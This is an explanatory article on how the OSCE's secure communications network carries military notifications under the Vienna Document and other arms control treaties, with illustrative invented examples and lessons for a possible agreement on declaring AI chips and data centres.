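# The OSCE Communications Network for military notifications, and what it suggests for an AI compute agreement

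## What the network is and which agreements use it

The OSCE Communications Network, also called CommsNet, is a secure electronic system through which governments in Europe, North America and Central Asia send each other official information about their armed forces. The OSCE, or Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, is a body of 57 states based in Vienna. The Netherlands set up the network in 1992. According to the OSCE's *Communications Network* page, the network now connects around 150 end-user stations in almost all of the 57 capitals and runs around the clock.

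An end-user station is a PC with a cryptographic device that encrypts everything sent between the capital and Vienna over the internet. The stations are in foreign and defence ministries, the military agencies that handle arms inspections, and ministries and agencies responsible for cybersecurity. There are about 150 stations in fewer than 57 capitals, an average of close to three per capital. The network's backbone servers are in a secure location in Vienna.

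The OSCE runs three custom-made applications on this equipment. States use the first for formal communication under several arms control agreements and a newer set of OSCE measures on cybersecurity. They use the second to submit their yearly declarations of military forces, and the third to analyse everything they have exchanged since the network began.

The network delivers and stores what states declare. Inspectors and observers, not the network, check whether the declarations are true. Other agreements would also need some way to deliver and store declarations. States that agreed to declare their AI chips and data centres to one another, for instance, would need to send the same information to many governments in a form they could all compare. The network has done this for tanks and troops for more than thirty years.

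### The OSCE

The OSCE began about fifty years ago as a forum for talks between the West and the communist bloc, according to Swissinfo's *La OSCE supera un bloqueo de cuatro años al aprobar un presupuesto* (2026). Until the mid-1990s it was called the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, or CSCE, and older documents use those initials. Deutschlandfunk's *OSZE berät in Lugano über Ukraine und Friedensbemühungen* (2026) describes it as the only security organisation that includes all the European countries, the successor states of the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada. Russia and Ukraine are both still members.

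The OSCE's members, called participating States, decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC), in which all the participating States discuss military matters, is responsible for the network. The Conflict Prevention Centre (CPC), a department of the OSCE's Secretariat, operates it from day to day.

### The agreements behind the traffic

In October 1999 the FSC adopted a document, annexed to the OSCE's *Decision No. 5/99* (1999), that sets out what the network is for. Under it, the network carries messages for the Vienna Document, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE Treaty) and the Treaty on Open Skies, as well as other OSCE correspondence. Participating States can also agree among themselves to use the network for further purposes. The three agreements differ in which states belong to them, how strongly they bind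 those states, and how much of each still operates.

The Vienna Document covers the most states. It is a set of confidence- and security-building measures, which make military activity visible so that a neighbour does not mistake an exercise for the start of an attack. It grew out of the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which states promised early notice of exercises with 25,000 or more troops, and a Stockholm agreement of 1986 that added observers and verification (von Arx 2012, *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control*). Von Arx was coordinating the talks on the Vienna Document for the FSC's chair when he wrote this history. The states adopted the first version in 1990 and reissued it in 1992, 1994, 1999 and 2011. It applies to forces in Europe as far east as the Urals and in the Central Asian participating States.

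The document binds all the participating States politically but not legally, so a state that ignores it does not breach a treaty. States send each other several kinds of message under the document. Each state reports once a year on its forces, major weapons and plans to deploy new ones, and it also supplies information on its defence planning and military budget. It gives notice before major military activities and invites the others to observe them. It requests inspections of other states' forces and answers requests to inspect its own. It may also ask a neighbour to explain military activity that looks unusual.

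The 2011 version still applies in late 2026. Under its final provisions, the participating States are to meet at least every five years to update and reissue it. They have amended it several times since 2011, according to OSCE's *Key documents* page, but have never reissued it. Russia has also left some requests under it unanswered. Vindobona's *OSCE Security Conference in Vienna Seeks New Approaches to Arms Control* (2026) reports that the OSCE's Secretary General, Feridun Sinirlioğlu, was still proposing ways to modernise it at a conference in June 2026.

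The CFE Treaty goes further by setting legally binding limits on the main categories of heavy conventional weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, negotiated it at the end of the Cold War, and it entered into force on 9 November 1992. By the OSCE count, thirty states ratified it: the sixteen NATO members of the time, eight former Soviet republics and six other former members of the Warsaw Pact. In its early years the parties destroyed about 50,000 weapon systems. Both the treaty and the Vienna Document rely on exchanges of military information, verified by inspections, but von Arx calls the Vienna Document less intrusive. Because the treaty sets limits, the number of tanks a state declares is evidence of whether it has stayed within its ceiling, and not only information for its neighbours, as it is under the Vienna Document.

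Little of the CFE Treaty still operates. Russia suspended its implementation in 2007 and withdrew in 2023, and many of the remaining parties have since suspended the treaty too. It is still formally in force, but states that have suspended it no longer treat its reporting duties as binding.

The Treaty on Open Skies lets each party fly unarmed aircraft over the whole territory of the others, at short notice, to photograph military forces and activities. The treaty, signed in Helsinki on 24 March 1992, has been in force since 2002 and is also legally binding. Its traffic on the network is mostly arrangements for these flights. One state announces a flight, and the other has to answer in time to receive the aircraft.

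The OSCE counts 35 states that ratified the Open Skies Treaty, and its *Open Skies Consultative Commission* page puts the current number of parties at 32. The departures matter more than the count suggests because they include the United States, which left in 2020, and Russia, which gave notice of its withdrawal on 18 June 2021, according to the OSCE's *Conference of States Parties to the Open Skies Treaty* (2021). Open Skies remains in force among the other parties, and their commission in Vienna still meets every month. Vindobona's phrase "de facto end", applied to both Open Skies and the CFE Treaty, therefore overstates the legal position, but it is a fair description of the treaties' military value, since the flights that mattered most were those between Russia and the NATO countries.

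The network has outlasted much of the work it was built for, probably in part because the states did not tie it to any single agreement. Its rules once formed Chapter IX of the 1994 Vienna Document. In 1999 the OSCE replaced that chapter with a separate document, under which the network meets the needs of whichever treaties and agreements it supports. The same stations could therefore serve 57 states for one purpose and 30 for another, and the network kept running as the CFE Treaty declined.

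### Messages, notifications and the annual exchange

The participating States use "message" for any official communication between them over the network, and "notification" for a message in an agreed format that fixes which items of information the sender must give and in what order. Notice of a coming exercise is normally a notification. A paragraph of free text explaining why the exercise has grown larger than planned is a message but not a notification. Under the OSCE's 1999 rules, both count as official communications of the state that sends them, so a message typed by an officer at a defence ministry station commits the government much as a note from its ambassador would.

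In the annual exchange, each state submits data on its forces, equipment and plans. Under the Vienna Document, this takes place every December. The submissions are bulky, and a reader learns most from them by comparing a state's figures with another state's or with its own from the year before. Speed hardly matters, since a delay of a few hours harms nobody.

By contrast, a state alarmed by another's troop movements can demand an explanation under the risk-reduction chapter of the Vienna Document, and the other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory or never comes, the first state can call for an emergency meeting at about two days' notice. An explanation that arrives a week late may be useless, because the troops may already have crossed the border. States have seldom used this procedure. Von Arx counts two cases in the 1990s and three in the run-up to the August 2008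 war in Georgia, one started by Georgia and two by Russia.

Most of the traffic falls between these extremes. From 1992 to 2012 the participating States carried out an average of about 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year under the Vienna Document (an evaluation visit is a shorter check on whether a declared unit matches its description). That is two or three a week, each of which required a request from one state and an answer from another.

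The yearly data are soon out of date, whichever channel carries them. According to Vindobona, one of Sinirlioğlu's proposals in June 2026 was to replace the "rigid exchange of historical data" with a joint picture of the situation that states would keep current. The network already runs day and night and could probably carry the extra traffic, but getting 57 governments to agree to report more often would be harder.

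### Why embassies were not enough

The OSCE's 1999 document describes the network as a complement to diplomatic channels, which governments already used to send each other official statements and have kept. A foreign ministry typically drafts a note and sends it to its embassy abroad, which delivers it to the host country's foreign ministry. That ministry then passes it to whichever office needs it. This works well enough between two states.

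Delivering separate notes works less well among 57 states, because each state must deliver 56 of them to inform all the others. If every state does so once, that makes 57 × 56, or 3,192, deliveries, any of which can go astray or arrive late. A state using the network sends its message once, to a central server, which forwards it to the addressees.

The number of recipients does not by itself make a network necessary, though. The participating States have delegations in Vienna, where the annual exchange takes place, so a state could hand copies to everyone in one room. That works well for yearly data. Von Arx lists no FSC decision on distributing the exchanged information in electronic form until 2001, when the network was already nine years old. An agreement that required only a declaration every December could manage with a meeting and discs.

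Deadlines are the stronger reason for having the network. A 48-hour limit includes weekends, and the capitals of the participating States stretch from Washington to Ulaanbaatar, which is twelve or thirteen hours ahead. Each office that handles a note uses up some of that time. The network links the capitals directly, and many of its stations are in the agencies that have to act on a message. The participating States have also committed to monitoring it so that they can send and receive notifications at any hour, and each has named a point of contact able to do this. Under the 1999 rules, the CPC forwards messages for the few states without a connection.

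Language differences also cause delay. The OSCE has six working languages (English, French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish), and the formats exist in all of them, so an officer who reads only Russian can understand most of a notification from Madrid without waiting for a translator. The OSCE rules let the sender write free text in any of the six languages, but ask it to add a translation when the recipients need one to understand the message immediately. Each state also names at least two languages in which it would prefer to receive messages.

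The network also gives states a common record, which can help establish what a government declared and when. If a state says it gave notice of an exercise by diplomatic note and its neighbour says no notice came, each has only its own files as evidence. Network messages pass through servers that neither side runs, and the OSCE gives participating States an application for analysing the notifications accumulated since 1992. Checking whether the declared figures were true still requires someone to count the equipment on site.

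## How a message travels from one capital to the others

Suppose that Sweden wants another state to explain a large, unannounced troop movement. Under the Vienna Document, the other state has 48 hours to reply, and Sweden must also send its request to all the other participating States. An officer at an end-user station in Stockholm writes the request in the application for formal communication and selects the addressees. The message also needs a header in a standard format, under rules the OSCE adopted in May 1999 (OSCE, 1999).

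When the officer sends the message, the cryptographic device attached to the PC encrypts it, and it goes over the internet to the central server in Vienna. The server stores the message and then forwards it to the addressees, as the OSCE's *Decision No. 3/98* (1998) requires. Unlike a telephone call, this method, called "store and forward", works even when the sender and recipient are not connected at the same time. If the station in Ulaanbaatar has lost its connection, the server can keep Mongolia's copy until the connection returns, while the other states get theirs at once.

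The server then reports to Stockholm whether it delivered the message. It also logs the transaction. If one state's copy does not arrive, the officer can telephone that state or ask the embassy to deliver a note. The reply comes back by the same route, again with copies to everyone.

The OSCE's public description of today's network covers only the station, the encryption and the servers. The steps of storing, confirming and logging messages come from the 1998 decision. They probably still apply, because an official message system would be of little use without them.

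A confirmation of delivery means that a message has reached a machine, but someone still has to read it. The states planned round-the-clock contact points in the capitals when they planned the network, and in the CSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* (1990) they undertook to name them by 15 April 1991. The central server also has to be looked after around the clock. When the FSC hired a company to house it, the OSCE's *Decisión Nº 3/01* (2001) made the company responsible for keeping it running at all hours, including the electricity supply, air conditioning and regular checks.

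Under the 1990 document, a state could also reject a message unrelated to any agreed measure by informing the other participating States. The May 1999 rules repeated this right, but the document that the FSC adopted that October, which still governs the network, does not include it.

### States without a connection

Under the OSCE's October 1999 document, the CPC forwards a message to the few states that have no station only if the sender lists the CPC as an "information addressee", meaning a recipient that gets a copy but doesn't have to act on it. If the officer in Stockholm forgets to add the CPC, those states may not receive the message.

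Forwarding used to matter more than it does now. According to the OSCE's *Activities of the Secretariat*, an account of 2004, Malta connected that year, bringing the number of connected states to 48. The OSCE then had 55 participating States, so seven still depended on forwarding.

Forwarding is a weaker service than a direct connection. The confirmation Stockholm receives presumably shows only that the message reached the CPC, not the unconnected state. The 1999 document sets no deadline or method for forwarding. In 2004 the CPC had duty officers in a situation room around the clock. They could in principle have handled an urgent message at night, but the OSCE does not list this among their tasks. A delay would be harmless for an annual declaration, but an unconnected state that received a request for an explanation this way could lose several of its 48 hours to reply.

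### The ten technical requirements

National experts in the Communications Group drew up the requirements at a meeting in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 1998, and the FSC endorsed them three weeks later. The decision lists the requirements without reasons, so the right-hand column below gives the most likely purpose of each.

| Requirement of 1998 | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. The network uses common, officially recognised standards | A capital cannot connect because its equipment is incompatible, or every capital depends on one supplier |
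| 2. System administration and the central mail server are in one location | Different offices run the network in different ways and nobody can trace a fault |
| 3. Users have several ways to connect to the server | One broken line cuts off a capital |
| 4. The system can store and forward messages | A message disappears because the recipient's station is offline |
| 5. Users' hardware can run the agreed operating system | A station cannot run the software that the others use |
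| 6. The system confirms delivery and indicates non-delivery | A state denies receiving a message, or the sender never learns that it went astray |
| 7. The network supports verification of a message's origin | Someone forges a message in another state's name |
| 8. The network supports methods to ensure integrity and privacy | Someone alters the text on the way, or an outsider reads it |
| 9. The network supports methods to prevent unauthorised access | An intruder uses a station or the server |
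| 10. The central server keeps a complete transaction log | Two states disagree about an exchange and have only their own files as evidence |

Several of these matter most in combination. If the state that Sweden questioned misses the 48-hour deadline but insists that it replied in time, the log should show when its reply reached the server and when the server passed it on. If the state says it never received the request, Sweden can point to the confirmation of delivery. If it says that the reply in the log is a forgery, or that someone changed the wording, the checks on origin and integrity should settle the matter. Without them, the log would show that a message passed through at a certain time, but the state could still disown the contents.

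The strength of this evidence depends on methods that the decision leaves open. For example, the network has to "support" verification of origin, but two very different techniques would meet that requirement. One is a digital signature, a code attached to the message that only the sender's station can produce and every recipient can check, so even the server's operator could not forge it. The other is for the server to identify which station sent the message and confirm its origin to the recipients, who would then be relying on the server and the people who run it. The OSCE's public description does not specify which technique the network uses.

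If an intruder took control of a genuine station, such as a PC in a defence ministry, a false message sent from it would pass every check of origin, because it really would come from that station. The 1999 rules treat every message as an official communication of the sending state, so the government would have to disown the false one quickly by other means. Keeping intruders away from the stations is mostly the job of each state, which runs its own.

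The 1998 list replaced one in the Vienna Document 1990. The earlier list was mainly about getting messages through. It said that the network should protect the integrity of messages, but did not cover confirming delivery, verifying origin, preventing unauthorised access or keeping a log. By 1998 the states had used the network for more than five years, and most of what they added would help to show afterwards who had sent what to whom. They may have added these requirements because of disputes over particular messages, or only to catch up with what commercial mail systems could do by then.

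They also stopped naming particular technologies. The 1990 list specified the X.25 standard, while the 1998 list requires only common, officially recognised standards. This made it possible to replace the lines without renegotiating the requirements. Under the October 1999 document, the Communications Group reviews the requirements as technology advances and drafts any updates.

### From X.25 lines to the internet

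X.25 is a standard from the 1970s for connecting computers to public data networks, which in most of Europe belonged to the national telephone companies. The sender's computer sets up a route to the recipient through the network, called a virtual circuit, and splits the message into small packets. The network carries the packets along that route in order. At each stage the equipment checks them for damage and resends any that are damaged. This method, called packet switching, lets many customers share the same lines, so none of them needs a dedicated cable. It suited governments that sent each other short texts at irregular intervals, often over poor telephone lines.

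In a technical annex to the Vienna Document 1990, the states chose X.25 and agreed to use public data services "wherever possible", which suggests they did not expect every country to have such services. The network would have a single message switch. The annex mentions X.400, an international standard for electronic mail, as a possible basis for the software, and sets a PC-compatible computer as the minimum hardware in the capitals.

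The annex also states that "no encryption is required" and relies on address codes, which direct each message to the right recipients, to keep messages private. These codes do not stop anyone who can tap a line, including the telephone company, from reading the messages. The states probably accepted this because so much of the traffic was going to all of them anyway. Under the 1990 document, for example, a request for an explanation had to go to every participating State, including the Soviet Union and the United States.

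Originally, under the 1990 document, states would "preferably" use the network for requests about unusual military activities, reports of hazardous incidents, and communications about compliance and verification. They still sent advance notice of exercises, due at least 42 days beforehand, through diplomatic channels. Embassies could easily deliver a note in that time, so the states seem to have built the network for urgent messages.

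The network's start date is not entirely clear. Tech Monitor's *CSCE Gets Network from Cap Gemini Sogeti and H-P* (1991), a short trade report dated 6 November, says that the two companies had finished installing a $1.35 million network (about $35,500 per country) connecting offices of the 38 member countries. The OSCE, however, says that the Netherlands established the network in 1992.

The number of countries fits the earlier date. Thirty-four states adopted the Vienna Document in November 1990, and Albania, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania joined the CSCE during 1991, which makes 38. But the network probably did not connect all 38, because Malta, one of the original 34, joined it only in 2004, according to the OSCE. Tech Monitor was therefore probably describing a contract to equip a network for 38 countries. The two dates most likely differ because the companies finished the installation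 in late 1991 and the network entered regular service in 1992, with some capitals connecting later. Neither source confirms this, and the OSCE may just be giving an approximate date.

X.25 stayed in use for at least ten years. In June 2000 the FSC decided to upgrade the network, but the work was unfinished a year later, and the decision of June 2001 kept the X.25 lines for the time being. The FSC chose a replacement in July 2002. The OSCE's *Beschluss Nr. 12/02* (2002) approved a virtual private network, or VPN, which gives its users private links over lines that they share with others, normally by encrypting the traffic. The FSC wanted the new system in place within six to twelve months of awarding the contract, if possible.

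The changeover was slow. In November 2002 the OSCE extended services to the old central server until the end of June 2003 and asked the Communications Group for a changeover plan with dates, countries and a procedure (*Decision No. 14/02*, 2002). Three weeks later it authorised the Secretariat to continue those services as needed, with no end date (*Decision No. 19/02*, 2002). In 2004 the Communications Group began moving the network to a new operating system and a simpler architecture. The OSCE's account of that year does not make clear whether this was the delayed move to the VPN or a further change.

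The installation that Tech Monitor describes came roughly a year after the Vienna Document 1990, but the replacement was still under way more than three years after the decision to upgrade. Replacing a network in use is harder than building one because every capital has to change its equipment while messages keep flowing. The FSC asked for a plan listing countries and dates, which suggests that capitals were to switch over in stages. If so, the old and new systems would have had to work side by side. States that build a shared channel should expect to rebuild it later while it is in use.

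Stations now send encrypted traffic over the internet. The OSCE does not say on its public page when this began. It most likely began with the VPN of 2002, although the decision approving that VPN does not name the internet as the carrier. The current hardware is almost certainly newer than 2004, since few organisations keep office computers for twenty years.

### What stops if Vienna fails

The states have always wanted the centre of the network in one place. The 1990 annex specified a single location for the message switch, the 1998 requirements did the same for the mail server and system administration, and the OSCE now says its servers are in a secure location in Vienna. Using a single site makes the network easier to run and gives everyone the same record, but all traffic depends on that site.

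If the servers there stopped working, the capitals could not reach each other over the network. Messages already delivered to the stations would be safe. Those still waiting on the servers would arrive late, or never arrive if the failure destroyed the only copies. The sender might not know which addressees had received a message. States would also lose access to the central log during the failure, and the CPC could not forward messages it had not received.

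The network's protections mostly deal with smaller failures. A capital that loses one line can connect another way, and a government with stations in three ministries can use another if one breaks. Neither protection helps when the server itself is down. The OSCE mentions "servers" in the plural, so one machine may be able to take over from another, but it does not say whether there is a spare set in a different building or city. The "back-up procedure" in the FSC's decisions of 2001 and 2002 was a temporary contract for housing the existing server, so it is not evidence of a spare set.

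That contract also shows that a central server can be at risk without any technical fault. The Netherlands planned to stop running the server in The Hague on 1 July 2001. The FSC decided only eleven days before that date to move it to Vienna, and had not yet announced which company would take it.

If the network failed, governments could fall back on telephones, embassies and their delegations in Vienna, and their obligations would continue. The 1990 document says that states will "preferably" use the network for urgent requests, so a state could not refuse to explain a troop movement on the grounds that the server was down, and the 48-hour deadline would still apply.

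The harm from a network failure would depend mainly on its timing. At the usual pace of two or three inspections and evaluation visits a week, a day without the network would have delayed only a handful of messages. During a crisis, a day's outage would take up half the time allowed for an explanation. An attacker who wanted to cause confusion would strike then, and embassies would have to deliver dozens of notes at once.

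### Whether the operator can read the traffic

The OSCE says that the cryptographic device at each station encrypts all communication "to and from Vienna over the internet", so someone tapping the line between Stockholm and Vienna should see only scrambled text. We can't tell from this statement what happens when the message reaches the server.

The OSCE's description fits two common designs for such a system, link encryption and end-to-end encryption. With link encryption, the server in Vienna decrypts each incoming message and encrypts it again for each addressee. Whoever controls the server can read the message while it is decrypted, which may be only for a moment. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's station encrypts the message so that only the addressees can decrypt it, and the server forwards it without decrypting it.

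Link encryption seems more likely. The OSCE describes the protection as covering the path between the capitals and Vienna, which is how link encryption is normally described. The June 2001 decision also suggests link encryption, at least for the network of that time. It gave a two-person team in the CPC full remote administration of the central server, including the security system of its Microsoft Exchange mail software. Administrators of an ordinary mail server can usually read the messages on it unless the senders have encrypted them separately. The same decision required the company housing the server to prevent unauthorised access and to keep information from unauthorised staff. That requirement would have mattered less if the server had held only encrypted text, although records of who wrote to whom are also worth protecting.

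I would not treat the rule on unconnected states as evidence of end-to-end encryption. Senders have to add the CPC as an addressee before it forwards a message, which might seem unnecessary if the CPC could already read everything on the server. But the rule may well limit what CPC staff are allowed to do with other governments' messages, whatever the equipment makes possible. It also leaves each sender to decide whether the CPC gets a copy.

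Much of the traffic needs little secrecy within the OSCE, because notifications under the Vienna Document typically go to all the participating States, including rivals. The CPC also needs to see many of them for its own work. In 2004 its staff prepared monthly and quarterly surveys of how states were carrying out their confidence-building measures, which would have been hard to do without reading the notifications or summaries of them.

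It matters more for messages meant for only some states. Only thirty states ratified the CFE Treaty, but the Secretariat that runs the server works for all 57 OSCE states and employs people from countries outside the treaty. Two governments arranging an inspection may also prefer to keep their correspondence private. They could encrypt the text before sending it, but they would have to exchange keys first, and the network's software could not process the contents.

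Even with end-to-end encryption, the operator could record that one defence ministry wrote to another six times in a night, because the server needs an address to deliver each message. The complete log that the 1998 requirements call for preserves such patterns, which in a crisis might reveal almost as much as the messages themselves.

An operator who can decrypt messages may also be able to change them. Digital signatures from the sender's station would expose any change, and for the Vienna Document this protection arguably matters more than secrecy. A state can tolerate the CPC knowing how many tanks it has declared, but it would be much worse if the other states received a different number from the one it sent.

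States declaring AI chips and data centres would probably care more about secrecy. A data centre's exact location or chip count could help a saboteur or a commercial competitor, and some states might want to share such details with only a few others. Before building a shared channel, the states would need to decide whether its operator could decrypt the messages, because that choice affects the design of every station.

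A central server that holds readable messages is also an attractive target for outsiders. The OSCE disclosed in late 2016 that it had suffered a cyber-attack, but its public page on the network does not mention the attack or explain how separate the network's servers are from the Secretariat's ordinary office systems. The danger would depend largely on that separation. An intruder in the office systems could have read any notifications that staff had copied into their files, but might have reached the server only if the two systems shared machines, passwords or administrators' computers.

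Governments once had a way to check such things for themselves. Under the decision of June 2001, any delegation could send its own experts to visit the central server if it arranged the visit with the CPC's network team.

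## Formats, software and the annual exchange

Even if a message arrives intact, it is of little use if the officer who reads it cannot tell what the numbers refer to. If a state writes that its exercise "will involve about 300 armoured vehicles", the reader does not know whether the figure includes tanks, armoured ambulances or the vehicles of allied units. An agreed format removes much of this doubt because it has separate fields for battle tanks and armoured combat vehicles, always in the same order, and the agreement defines both terms.

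Fixed positions spare the recipient a translation and let software do some of the reading. Someone has to read a diplomatic note to find out whether it gives the end date of an exercise, but a simple program can detect an empty end-date field.

A fixed format also makes it easier to compare one year with another. An analyst can plot a brigade's tank count over twenty years in minutes if it is always in the same data field. When the figures are scattered through prose, the analyst has to find each one and work out whether the writer counted the same things as the year before.

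### Six working languages

The formats exist in all six OSCE working languages, but some have fields for narrative text, and some messages don't fit any format. In both cases, the OSCE's 1999 rules let the sender choose which working language to write in. Swedish, Polish, Ukrainian and Turkish are not among the six, so officers in Stockholm, Warsaw, Kyiv and Ankara always write free text in a foreign language.

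The duty to add a translation is weak, because states promise only to give "due consideration" to making messages quick to send and easy to understand. The preferred languages that each state names are not binding either. If Spain asked for Spanish and French, and Kazakhstan for Russian and English, no single language would suit both. Sweden could write to all the participating States in English and add a French translation for Spain, or it could send only the English.

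Formats suit notice of an exercise, which is mostly numbers, dates and coordinates. A request to explain a troop movement needs several sentences on what the sender has seen and why it is worried, and the answer also takes several sentences. Formats therefore help least with the messages that have the 48-hour deadline, where a mistranslated sentence could do the most harm.

### Giving notice of a large exercise

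The Vienna Document requires notice when a military activity reaches any one of four thresholds, as the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* sets out:

- 9,000 troops, including support troops
- 250 battle tanks
- 500 armoured combat vehicles
- 250 artillery pieces, mortars and multiple rocket launchers of 100 mm calibre or more

An activity counts if it reaches a threshold at any time, even for a day.

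Suppose Sweden plans an exercise called Birch 27, with Finnish and Norwegian units, to start on Monday 10 May 2027. It will involve 11,400 troops, enough that Sweden has to notify the other OSCE states even though the numbers of tanks, armoured vehicles and guns are all below their thresholds. Sweden must give notice at least 42 days before the start, so by 29 March. That is Easter Monday, so the officer in Stockholm sends the notification on Wednesday 24 March, 47 days ahead.

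The table below gives the kinds of information the Vienna Document requires in such a notice. Its layout differs from the official format, and all its entries are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name of the activity | Birch 27 |
| General purpose | Training two brigades to defend and retake ground together (free text) |
| States taking part | Sweden, Finland, Norway |
| Level of command | Division |
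| Start and end dates | 10 May to 21 May 2027 |
| Total troops | 11,400 |
| Troops by state | Sweden 8,200; Finland 2,400; Norway 800 |
| Formations | One mechanised brigade and one infantry brigade, with attached battalions |
| Battle tanks | 96 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 430 |
| Anti-tank missile launchers on armoured vehicles | 24 |
| Artillery, mortars and rocket launchers, 100 mm and above | 72 |
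| Helicopters | 30 |
| Aircraft sorties planned | 220 |
| Purpose of air missions | Supporting ground troops (free text) |
| Area | Between 65°40′ and 66°20′ north, 20°30′ and 22°00′ east |
| Phases | Arrival 10–12 May; exercise 13–19 May; return 20–21 May |
| Changes from the annual calendar | Troops up from 9,800 (free text) |

Only three of the eighteen fields contain much prose that a reader might need to translate.

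Software can also check a notice like this one for errors. The three national contingents should add up to the total, and they do (8,200 + 2,400 + 800 = 11,400). The phases should fall within the start and end dates. The coordinates should describe an area within the zone that the Vienna Document covers. If the officer typed 14,100 as the total by mistake, a program could flag the mismatch before the notice left Stockholm.

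The 42-day deadline is hard to automate because some later notifications comply with the rules. States sometimes call out troops without warning to test their readiness, and the Vienna Document lets them give notice of these exercises when the troops start. A program could ask the officer to confirm that a late notification is for an exercise of this kind, but it would have to accept the answer.

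A state need not send notice of exercises below the thresholds. By 2006 the FSC had decided to encourage each state to give voluntary notice of its largest exercise even if that one is also below them, according to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance for the Implementation of the Vienna Document 1999 and Associated Documents* (2006). This manual for the American armed forces covers the 1999 Vienna Document, whose rules on exercises and force data are largely the same as those in the 2011 version.

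### Numbers that connect messages

If Norway later doubled its contingent, Sweden would send a second notification with the new figures. The other governments would need to know which notification it replaced, and the simplest way to show this is a reference number. Under New START, the US–Russian nuclear treaty of 2010, a notification's number showed the sending party, the year, its place in that year's sequence and the format number, according to rules published by the US Department of Defense.

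Network notifications probably need much the same information. Under such a system, the notice of Birch 27 might be Sweden's fourteenth of 2027, in the format for prior notification of an exercise. The correction would have its own number and cite the original notice's number. Software could then display the two together, and an officer could find every exercise notice from the past ten years by searching for the format number, without opening the messages.

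Numbering messages in sequence can also reveal that one is missing, though less reliably among many states than between two. If only two states exchange messages and one receives numbers 14 and 16, number 15 has been lost. With 57 states, number 15 may have been sent to another state.

### Requesting an inspection

Kazakhstan has read the notice and wants to inspect the exercise area. Under the Vienna Document, any participating State may ask to inspect an area in another state, which must reply within 24 hours. The inspectors may enter 36 hours after the request, and the inspection may last no more than 48 hours. Times in this example are in UTC because Astana and Stockholm are three hours apart in May.

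| Time (UTC) | What happens |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 12 May, 08:00 | Kazakhstan sends its request |
| Wednesday 12 May, 15:30 | Sweden accepts and confirms the point of entry |
| Thursday 13 May, 08:00 | Sweden's deadline for replying |
| Thursday 13 May, 20:00 | The inspectors enter Sweden |
| Saturday 15 May, 20:00 | The inspection ends at the latest |

The request has to give Sweden enough information to receive the team. It states the reasons for the inspection, the coordinates of the area, the team's preferred point of entry, how the team will travel, and whether it wants to inspect from the ground, from the air or both. It also includes the inspectors' personal details for visas and their preferred working language. Sweden's reply answers these points one by one. If Sweden cannot offer a helicopter, for example, it has to tell Kazakhstan before the team leaves Astana.

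A missing detail causes more trouble in this request than in an exercise notice sent weeks ahead. If Kazakhstan left out the point of entry, Sweden would have to write back, wait for an answer and then arrange transport, all within 36 hours. A program that blocked any request with that field empty would prevent this.

The time of sending can also matter because the Vienna Document does not require a state to accept more than three inspections a year. If two requests arrive on the same morning and only one inspection remains, the order in which they arrived may decide which state gets it, and the central log should show that order.

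### The notification software

States prepare and send these notifications with the Integrated Notification Application (INA). The OSCE's *Invitation for pre-qualification, for the provision of Life-Cycle Support* (2021) lists INA with Automated Data Systems (ADS) and the Information Management and Reporting System (iMARS). These are almost certainly the three custom-made applications that the OSCE describes on its public page without naming. INA would be the one for formal communication, ADS for annual force data and iMARS for analysis.

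"Integrated" presumably means that one program handles notifications under several agreements, so an officer can use it to arrange both a Vienna Document inspection and an Open Skies flight.

The tender notices give little detail about what INA does on the screen, but the 1999 rules give a fair idea. Under them, the network supports preparing notifications as well as sending and receiving them. The officer in Stockholm would choose the agreement and the format and fill in the fields. INA could then check for empty fields, impossible dates and totals that do not add up, although the OSCE has not said publicly which of these checks INA makes. Once the officer approves the notification, INA would put it in the agreed format and send it. The recipient could view the same entries under French or Russian field names.

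Every capital needs compatible software. The 1999 rules commit states to the "proper utilization of agreed software applications" and make the Communications Group responsible for managing the network's hardware and software versions. A capital with an outdated version might be unable to open a new format, or might show an entry in the wrong field, which is worse because the error may go unnoticed.

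The OSCE hires companies to maintain INA. The work includes technical support, writing user documentation and helping to test new versions before the OSCE accepts them, according to a notice for one of these contracts, *The Provision of life-cycle support and technical consultative services*. The OSCE (2016) sought a company to support INA for five years, and in December 2021 it sought one to support all three applications for up to five years. A contract awarded soon afterwards would run out in about 2027, so the OSCE may already be planning the next one. A new company has to learn how software for several arms control agreements works while officers in dozens of capitals depend on it.

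### Assembling the annual exchange

The annual exchange is much larger than a notification. Each state submits it by 15 December, with figures that forecast its forces on 1 January. If a unit loses ten tanks to repair or transfer between those dates, a figure given in good faith will be slightly wrong.

The American manual shows what goes into it. For each combat unit and for the larger formations above it, a state gives:

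- the name and the next higher headquarters
- whether it is active
- the normal peacetime location of its headquarters
- its authorised peacetime strength
- its major weapons and equipment

The 1999 version, published by CVCE (2005), a research archive on European integration, lists the equipment categories for land forces as battle tanks, helicopters, armoured combat vehicles, armoured combat vehicle look-alikes, anti-tank missile launchers on armoured vehicles, artillery and armoured bridge-layers. A look-alike is built on the same hull as a troop carrier but used as something else, such as a command post. Reporting look-alikes separately helps inspectors, who might otherwise count them as troop carriers and accuse the state of hiding some.

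Under the 1999 version of the OSCE text, a state with no forces to report must tell the others so. The Holy See or Liechtenstein could do this in one line. Without that line, the other states could not tell a government that has nothing to declare from one that has forgotten or refused.

Someone in each capital has to collect all this from the armed forces. The American manual divides the work among the military services, the regional commands, the Defense Department's agencies and the State Department. According to the manual, the Pentagon had replaced its older notification database with a web-based one, the Arms Control Enterprise System. A large country may therefore keep its data in a national system and then transfer them to the OSCE's application, while a small country with three brigades could type them in directly.

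States also describe their equipment. When the United States deploys a new type of major weapon in the zone for the first time, it supplies technical data and photographs. If another state has already done so for the same model, the United States can instead confirm that the earlier data are correct and add the American name if it is different. This saves work and reduces the chance of conflicting descriptions of the same weapon.

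The move to electronic submission took years. The 1999 rules already tasked the Communications Group with organising "automated annual data exchanges". Two years later the FSC adopted a decision on distributing the information electronically. On 15 December 2002 the United States gave every participating State a CD-ROM with updated data and digital photographs of its equipment, but someone still had to hand over each disc and the recipient had to copy the files. States now submit their force data through ADS, so delegations no longer need to carry the figures to Vienna, though governments may still meet there for the exchange.

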